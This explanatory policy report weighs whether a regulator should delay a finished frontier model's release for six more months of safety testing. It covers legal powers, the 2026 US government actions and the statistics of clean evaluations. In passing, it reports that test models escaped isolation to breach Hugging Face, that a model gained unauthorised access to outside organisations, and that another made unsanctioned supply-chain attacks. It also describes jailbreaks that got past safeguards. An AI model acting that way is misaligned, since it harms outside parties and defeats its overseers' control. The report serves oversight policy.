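# Deciding whether to delay the release of a more capable AI model for further safety testing

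## The decision a regulator faces

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. It is trained on very large amounts of data and can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Only a few companies build such models, most of them in the United States and China. They test each new model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before they sell it, and governments have lately begun to ask whether the companies alone should decide when the testing is done. A *hold* is a government order or request that delays the release of a finished model. Deciding whether to impose one is hardest when the tests have found nothing wrong.

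Alder, a hypothetical company, has finished training a model that is much more capable than anything on the market. Its own safety tests produced a *clean evaluation*, meaning that they found no serious problem, though they may have missed one. Alder wants to begin *general release*, which means offering the model to any customer, within weeks. Customers would use the model over the internet, and its weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which in effect are the model) would stay on Alder's machines. Alder's engineers already use the model in their daily work. A few rivals are some months behind. Nobody, including Alder, can show that the tests were complete, and the regulator is considering a proposal to hold the model for about six months of further testing.

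Much of this has real counterparts. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI officials described an upcoming model, Astra, as significantly more capable than the company's best public one (CNA, *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, 2026). Four weeks later, OpenAI held back a version of it, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI knew that the model did not reliably keep to what users had authorised. Alder's regulator has no such finding, so it would be delaying a product because of a fault that may not exist.

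### From training to release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer feeds the model vast amounts of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The result is a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines it with further examples and with rewards and penalties for good and bad outputs. The developer then builds a product around the model, adding a chat window, web access, tools for running code, and filters that block harmful requests or answers. Filters, monitoring and limits on access are all *safeguards*, meaning measures that limit misuse or unwanted actions.

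Developers typically alternate post-training with tests until the results meet their specifications. Some tests measure what the model can do, and others measure how it behaves when given tools and a difficult task. Red teams act as attackers and try to get past the safeguards.

The developer's own staff and systems then use the model before it goes on sale. This *internal deployment* may begin long before general release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a sequence of research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. A regulator who first hears of a model when the developer proposes to sell it therefore learns of it only after the company has started using it.

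### The harms at issue

Cyberattack is the best documented risk. Models can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Bengio and colleagues note that in one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-associated groups already use AI in their operations. Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws first, and it is uncertain which side gains more.

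The fear with biological and chemical weapons is that a model could give a novice help that once only an expert could give. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule this out. It is hard to assess how far the difficulty of getting materials and equipment would still stop such a person. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it had blocked scientists from using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

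A model may also take actions that nobody authorised. In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for open-source AI. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for the more serious case in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and in February 2026 they judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for that. The summer's incidents fell well short of it, but they showed that a model can do damage outside its developer's systems before any customer uses it.

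A hold on release prevents customers from misusing a model for as long as the hold lasts, but the model could still take unauthorised actions if the developer runs it internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a weapon depends on its safeguards and how the developer tests them. He argues that loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well the developer can look inside the model, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong.

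### What a hold is, and what it is not

Public argument often runs a hold together with other restrictions that reach different risks.

| Restriction | What it stops | Harms it can reach | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on release | General release of a finished model, for a time | Misuse by customers; unauthorised actions in customers' systems | Training, internal deployment, theft of the weights |
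| Pause in training | Work on a new and stronger model | All the harms that the new model might bring | Every model that already exists |
| Licence | Release, or training, without prior permission | Whatever its conditions cover | Whatever its conditions omit |
| Recall | Further use of a model already on the market | Future harm from that model | Harm already done; copies outside the developer's control |
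| Limit on internal deployment | Some or all use by the developer's staff and systems | Unauthorised actions inside or from the company; unchecked use of the model to build its successors | Misuse by customers, if release goes ahead |

A pause in training would not affect Alder's model, which is already trained. A licence differs from a hold mainly in what happens while the regulator is undecided. Under a licensing system, Alder cannot release the model until the regulator is satisfied. If the regulator can only order a hold, Alder can release the model unless the regulator steps in.

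Instead of a hold, a regulator could allow the release and have the model recalled if problems appear. A recall works only while the developer controls every copy, so nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Alder could switch its own model off within the day, but that would not undo an attack already carried out with it. American officials used both a hold and something close to a recall in June 2026. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models after an export-control order, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* (2026).

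Limits on internal deployment get less attention, but they cover a developer's own use of a model, which a hold on release does not. OpenAI accepted the principle in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which requires safeguards during development as well as at release for systems in its highest capability category, "Critical". The Brazilian magazine Exame reports in *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) that Amodei wants the law to make developers wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model in research on its successors' capabilities.

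Readers can confuse these measures when a company adopts several at once. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models, a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training its next model, and a 14-day wait before newly trained models assist with research on future ones. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), distinguished the three. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, mistakenly applied the six-week delay to the release instead of pre-training. The release pause had no fixed length and depended on improvements in Anthropic's misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful use.

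### Two ways to be wrong

The regulator can err by allowing the release of a dangerous model or by holding back a safe one. With the same evidence, a stricter rule makes the first error less common and the second more common. Only better evidence can reduce both. Holding the model for further testing may produce that evidence, but it will certainly delay the release. Bengio and colleagues describe the general problem as an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may impose measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed in the meantime.

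Releasing a harmful model is a more visible mistake than delaying a safe one. If criminals use Alder's model to shut down a hospital's computers, the attack has a date, a place and identifiable victims, and Alder's logs may tie it to the model. Reporters will ask who allowed the release. If the regulator delays a model that would have done no harm, a patient might wait some months longer for a diagnosis that the model would have suggested, or a programmer might miss a flaw that a thief later finds. Neither of them will connect the loss with the delay, and nobody could prove the connection if they did. The mistake stays hidden even after the model is released, because the extra tests found nothing and the regulator seems to have been prudent. On this reasoning, an official whose main aim is to avoid blame will delay releases too often.

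This is partly right, but officials also face pressure to allow a release. When a hold prevents a disaster, nobody sees what was prevented, so the official gets no credit. Alder, which would lose from a needless hold, knows roughly what each week costs it and can pay people to explain this to politicians. Officials also answer to governments with their own views. CBS News reported that in September 2026 President Trump was calling the worry that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax", so an American official that month had reasons to fear blame for a hold as well as for a release. Whether regulators lean towards caution or permission therefore depends on the government. Under any government, though, anyone who counts only the victims they can name will underestimate the harm caused by waiting.

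### Where the six months come from

The figure comes from two sources, both from spring 2023, and neither is an estimate of how long it takes to test a finished model.

In its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked every AI laboratory to stop training any system stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months or longer. The letter gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The institute wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it said that it did not mean products already on the market, and conceded that the necessary work on governance would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".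 It hoped a pause would help to build political will, but no pause followed.

The institute's further argument, that six months was too short for others to catch up, does not apply to Alder. The letter's pause would have bound every leading laboratory at once, while a hold on one model binds one company. The gaps between developers have also become small. Amodei estimates in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that the gap between American developers is now seldom longer than a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months.

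The other source is the release of GPT-4, which is a better precedent than the letter because it concerns a finished model. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and went on sale in March 2023. In between, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test it, trained it to refuse certain requests, and built classifiers to detect abuse. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company said the interval was more than six months and that later models might need longer. Windows Central reported that one person familiar with the testing later said it had found dangerous capabilities only after two months, which suggests that a short test would have missed them.

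Still, OpenAI waited voluntarily, and Ryan Lowe, who co-led its alignment team, told Fortune (2023) that the company spent the six months working on ease of use as well as safety. Much of the benefit came from changing the model. An order that only forbids release for six months does not guarantee that a developer will do any of this work.

Release cycles have become much shorter since. By April 2025 testers had days to evaluate OpenAI's o3 model, according to a Financial Times investigation that The Decoder summarised in *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* (2025). In 2026 OpenAI gave the first outside partners access to GPT-5.6 in late June and was deciding whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra by late September. At that pace a six-month hold lasts about two product cycles, and Alder's model could be behind its rivals' newest models by the end of it. Amodei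 called Anthropic's six-week delay "substantial", and the hold proposed for Alder is more than four times as long. The regulator therefore has no particular reason to choose six months. If the tests are worth waiting for, the hold should last as long as they take.

### The questions to answer

The order of the questions matters because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary. For instance, a regulator without the power to delay a model's release does not need a precise estimate of what would be lost by delaying it.

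1. What powers does the regulator have, and how have governments used theirs so far?
2. How much reassurance does a clean evaluation give? This depends on the *detection rate*, the chance that testing finds a serious fault if the model has one. What is left over is the *remaining risk*: the chance that the model has a serious fault after its tests came back clean.
3. What could more months of testing find that the first round did not?
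4. What does a six-month wait cost, and who bears it?
5. What will rivals do in the meantime? If they release similar models, some of the harms and benefits of Alder's will arise anyway. That share is the *displacement*.
6. Would a milder measure do most of the work? One candidate is *staged release*, in which vetted users get access first and the developer widens the circle in steps.
7. Does a hold come out ahead once the regulator puts risk, cost and displacement into one calculation, and how far does the result depend on guesses?
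8. If the regulator does order a hold, what should the order require, and which *exit condition*, a finding or date fixed in advance, brings it to an end?

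## The powers to hold back a model and their use in 2026

China is the only large AI market that legally requires developers to get clearance before offering a model to the public. The European Union can restrict a model or have it withdrawn, three American states require disclosure, and Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. American officials still kept two companies' models off the open market in June 2026. They used an export statute against Anthropic and made a request to OpenAI, which complied.

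### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to do serious harm across the EU market. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and a model as capable as Alder's would almost certainly have needed more. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission may hear of a model during training. The developer must also run adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

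A developer that has done all this can release its model without waiting for an answer, but the Commission can still intervene. Article 93 lets it request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and sets no time limit. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

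The article lets the Commission ask for extra safeguards only if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, but oddly sets no such condition for withdrawal, which is the harsher step. EU law requires all such measures to be proportionate, so the Commission would probably still struggle to defend a six-month ban on a model with a clean evaluation. With Alder, it would do better to start by running its own evaluation, for which it can demand access to the model, including the source code.

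China comes closer to requiring approval before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could sway opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers general-purpose chatbots. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, describes the result as a government veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what those products may output. The institute is a critic, but the official testing standard of 2024 supports that description, since most of it concerns the content of a model's answers. A model that refuses to discuss forbidden subjects could pass even if it were very good at breaking into a hospital's computers. The Measures also do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Alder's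 regulator could copy the procedure, but it would have to replace most of the tests.

### The American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. All three require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, Senator Scott Wiener's office presented the California bill as the first in the country to require transparency about safety plans for the most advanced models. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sees an emerging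 consensus around such published frameworks.

None of these laws lets an official stop a release. Incident reports also tend to come too late to inform a release decision. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the California and New York definitions of a critical safety incident mostly require actual harm, such as a death or the loss of property, although they also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape controls.

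SB 53 can restrain a release indirectly because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Alder's model has not failed any test, but if Alder had promised to hold back any model that failed a certain test and then sold one that did, the state's attorney general could sue. The penalty could not exceed $1 million per violation.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

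### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three substantial bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had proposed by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block a dangerous model.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who had announced an outline for bipartisan legislation on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office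 of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes that version. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support.

Two narrower proposals also include a power to stop a model. One is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Broadband Breakfast covers in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The other is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately. Politico uncovered it in October, and Reuters summarised it in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, published by CNA.

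| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they would need | Could it reach a model before its first sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Nothing, since the developer needs approval | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Secretary of Commerce | A judgement that the model seems unacceptably dangerous | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | The Secretary of Commerce | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, including in development and internal use |
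| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | An incident outside structured testing | Apparently not |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Yes |

Alder's clean evaluation would help it under any of these, but far more under some than others. The July version of FRONTIER defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed causes, such as help with a biological or cyber weapon, or a model that escapes its developer's control. "Imminent" means this risk is present or impending. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and it would lapse after 45 days.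 A final order would require the written finding and lapse after 90 days, and renewing it would require a fresh finding. Consecutive provisional and final orders would last 135 days in total, so even a regulator with the necessary evidence would have to make the finding again to hold a model for six months.

Alder's regulator suspects that the tests missed something, but it does not have evidence that any danger is imminent. Another part of the July version of FRONTIER sets a more suitable standard. Independent verifiers would assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. But a verifier that found a developer had not done so would have to refer the model to the Secretary only if it also judged the danger imminent.

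MONITOR would set up a licensing system, so Alder would have to make the case for approval, and its main argument would be the clean evaluation. Hashim and colleagues say the system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

They consider SAFE the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment, and the models would have to meet federal standards. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could limit how fast capabilities grow. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of the other provisions would take 18 months.

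The Kill Switch Act would not apply to Alder. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million to train and that earned an operator offering them to others at least $500 million in the previous year. Alder has earned nothing because nobody has bought it. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that breach either, because it began inside a structured test with an unreleased model.

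Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to a court and forbid every other federal body from suspending a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER. FRONTIER's July version has a similar clause, under which federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through its emergency orders. Had that been law in June, the Commerce Department would have needed either a finding of such risk or a different justification for the order it sent to Anthropic.

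None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that some sceptical Republicans may help them, but that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. SAFE has a single Republican sponsor.

### The executive order of 2 June

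The administration's own attempt at a review began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. Tech Policy Press reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some officials talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. A much milder draft order in May asked developers to volunteer their models for a government preview of up to 90 days and ruled out mandatory licensing.

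Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but he cancelled the signing. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. On 2 June he signed a revised version without a ceremony. It shortened the preview to 30 days. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who now works at the lobbying firm BGR, called the shorter preview "a minor win for the tech industry" in the firm's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and thought the rest of the order was substantially unchanged.

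The order required agencies to build a classified set of tests for cyber abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that, under this framework, developers would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom they would choose together with the government. General release could come later. The order expressly did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so it gave officials no power to block a release after examining a model.

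### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Ten days later the Commerce Department stopped two models that were already on the market. Claude Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most capable model, and Claude Fable 5 was the version open to the public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The letter barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody that day.

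The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department does not publish these letters and has often used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. A ban covering every foreign national had no precedent.

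Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds the letter relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

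The government did not publish its reasons, and according to Anthropic the letter did not detail the national security concern. Mayer Brown cites public reporting that an American company had told senior officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. The law firm thinks public information about those abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

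Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the finding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other companies' public models could do what the demonstration showed. It also pointed out that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a general way through. Anthropic argued that if a narrow weakness justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because nobody knows how to build safeguards without one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen under a statute, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

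Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because the evidence is not public. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the weakness minor, but the department relented fairly quickly. On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The second letter did not mention Fable 5, so the public still had neither model.

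The department lifted the controls on both on 30 June, after an 18-day suspension. In a public notice, which the software developer Willison (2026) copied to his blog, Anthropic said only that the controls had been lifted and that it would begin to restore access the next day. It mentioned no conditions. Other developers could not tell from the notice what had alarmed the government, whether Anthropic had changed anything in response, or what would lead the department to act again.

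### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6. After previewing the model to the government, it released it on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The White House had asked for the limit, and its science office and its cyber director's office took part in the talks, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the change "bad news" on social media. The company did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), but judged cooperation the quickest way to a wider release. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

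No law obliged OpenAI to agree. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic and that the export order worked as a threat to every other developer. This inference about OpenAI's motives is plausible, since the order was two weeks old and still in force for Fable 5. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that often opposes President Trump, but it concedes that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

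Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. As a result, developers outside the talks could not find out which models it covered or what standard those models had to meet.

Critics who otherwise disagree object to this. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. Brennan Center (2026), a liberal law and policy institute, called the ban on foreign users of Fable 5 chaotic and a possible preview of later regulation. RANE, which analyses political risk, warned that the new limits could slow American innovation and let Chinese rivals win foreign customers. The James Madison Institute fears that a White House that can block a company's revenue can extract whatever concessions it likes. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that quietly gives one party's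 national committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses access to the other party's committee.

Some secrecy may be justified, because a published account of a weakness in a model's safeguards would help attackers, and a published list of test questions would help developers train their models to pass. Neither reason justifies hiding what a company must do to have a restriction lifted. In June, Just Security asked for those conditions to be disclosed, along with a description of the threat and some indication of whether similar models would be treated the same way. It also noted that the suspension had fed speculation about motives, because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February.

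In the autumn the administration moved towards self-regulation. On 29 September the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord at the White House. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* quotes their promise of "four layers of controls and audits". These range from internal checks and outside auditors up to review by each company's board. Trump called the promises "morally binding".

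A new interagency body, the Super Intelligence Force, coordinates federal policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in early October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies have until 31 December to hire the auditors, and the White House wants the independent committees that will judge the companies' compliance to meet by 31 January 2027, as iDNES.cz reports in *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*. The accord does not empower the government to delay a release, but officials could still try to repeat what they did in June.

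### What American law permits

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it cannot give them power over private companies that Congress has not granted. Another article in Just Security argued that, for this reason, the administration could not lawfully have used the order of 2 June to set up a preclearance system without an existing or new statute to support it, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The Supreme Court has also made it harder for agencies to draw new powers from old statutes. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Under the "major questions" doctrine, they expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic importance, and a general power over the release of frontier models would surely qualify.

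Export control law avoids some of these obstacles. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to consult before they issue rules and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of what the Commerce Department does under that law from both provisions. Anthropic therefore could not have challenged the order just by arguing that the department's reasons were inadequate, though it could have claimed that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, did sue, asking a court to set the order aside on the ground that the department had exceeded its powers.

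Mayer Brown's analysis suggests that the customer had a serious argument against the controls. Export rules cover "technology", defined as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and the department never identified that item in its letter. It also treated remote use of a model as an export, though it had taken the opposite position on cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, all of which were still on its website. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, and there would be little need for the bill if the department already had that authority. The customer had much less to sue over once the department lifted the controls, so courts may not settle the question until officials impose similar controls again.

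Alder would be a clear test of the issue, since it would sell only remote access. Even if the department won, an export rule would be a poor way to hold back a model because it restricts only foreign users. Americans lost Fable 5 because Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality in an afternoon. A developer that had checked nationality beforehand could have kept selling at home.

A new statute like MONITOR or SAFE would remove the doubt about authority. Unless Congress included an exemption, it would also restore ordinary judicial review, in which a court checks whether the agency considered the evidence and gave a reasoned explanation. A regulator who held back Alder's model would have to explain why a clean evaluation was not enough, and why the hold should last six months when two might be sufficient. Consultation on each new testing standard could easily take longer than a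 product cycle. Congress could let the regulator skip consultation, as it does for exports, but developers would then lose a protection that the events of June gave them reason to want.

The First Amendment may limit any such statute. Courts are most suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that require permission before someone speaks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed period and must promptly justify a refusal in court. If releasing a model counts as speech, a six-month hold imposed by an official would fail that test.

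Whether it does is an open question. The nearest precedents come from disputes over the export licences that the government required for encryption software in the 1990s. A federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein* (1999) that requiring a licence to publish encryption source code was a prior restraint, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. Another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected expression, but accepted that what the code can do matters when a court weighs the government's interest in regulating it. The government would have the stronger argument against Alder, because Alder would be selling the use of a machine rather than publishing code, and the regulator is worried about what the machine can do. An open-weight developer would have a stronger claim than Alder, and a law that restricted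 research papers about models would be much harder to defend.

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process usually entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government takes its property away, or soon afterwards in an emergency. How much this protects a developer depends on what it already has. Under a licensing law, Alder would have only an application, and could demand little beyond fair consideration of it. Anthropic had contracts and paying customers when the June letter arrived, so it could have made a better case about the lack of warning than a developer whose model had never gone on sale. Neither company could count on compensation for a delay. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around a lake was not automatically a taking of the owners' land, and a six-month delay is much shorter.

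## What a clean safety evaluation does and does not show

How much a clean evaluation should reassure the regulator depends partly on whether Alder tested the model's dangerous capabilities, its behavior when it works on its own, or the strength of its safeguards.

### What developers test

To test for dangerous capabilities, a developer gives the model a task such as breaking into a computer network, often with the safeguards switched off. The result is clean if the model fails. OpenAI puts a model in its "Critical" category for cyber risk if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

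A clean result on a capability test is the most reassuring kind, because a criminal who gets past the safeguards of a model that cannot hack still cannot use it to hack. Such results are becoming rare. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's early tests of Astra could not rule out the Critical level, and that the finished model reached it. OpenAI announced at launch that Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking skill.

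This affects how the regulator interprets Alder's results. Models already on the market hack very well, and Alder's is more capable, so if Alder reported that its model was bad at hacking, the test was most likely flawed. A clean evaluation of Alder's model for cyberattack can therefore only mean that the safeguards held.

Tests of conduct put the model into a simulated job and record whether it lies, breaks rules or does things its user did not authorise. At OpenAI, such a test can block a new model from internal use. A clean result supports the claim that the model usually behaves well in situations like the simulated ones, so the result depends heavily on who wrote the simulations. OpenAI praised Astra for "respecting task boundaries" (quoted in Gooding). The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran its own simulations and found that Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain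 attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Both findings may be accurate, since a model that behaves well in most jobs can still behave recklessly in a particular one.

Safeguard tests measure how often the model or its filters block harmful requests, including ones that testers have disguised to get through ("jailbreaks"). OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also retries jailbreaks from earlier tests. A clean result shows that known attacks fail and that one group of attackers found no new ones in the time they had. Someone else may find one later, as apparently happened with Anthropic's Fable 5 after testers had spent thousands of hours on it.

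### How much 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose that Alder's testers sent the model 3,000 realistic requests and got no harmful answers. (This number and the others in Alder's case are illustrative.) The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the model fails on a share *p* of such requests, the chance that it gets through *n* independent requests without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually take the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5% as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. For 3,000 requests, it is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

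If customers send the model 10 million similar requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures a day. The real number could be much lower, or zero, because the 0.1% bound is only the highest rate that fits the results reasonably well. But Alder would need about 30 million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure a day. How much the failures matter depends on their type, since a single set of working instructions for a pathogen could be a catastrophe, while 10,000 rude answers would embarrass Alder.

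Even this bound assumes that customers' requests and the test requests are drawn at random from the same pool. Attackers' requests don't fit that assumption, because attackers reword a request until something works, and can then reuse or publish the version that worked. If a model refused 91.5% of disguised requests and each try were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a nearly 60% chance of getting through at least once. The real chance could be lower, because OpenAI makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky and monitors them more closely, or higher, because people learn from their failed attempts.

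The 3,000 trials may also provide less information than 3,000 independent trials would. If the testers wrote 300 requests and ran each one ten times, and the model's answers to the same request hardly varied, they really tested about 300 cases. The upper bound is then about 1% instead of 0.1%.

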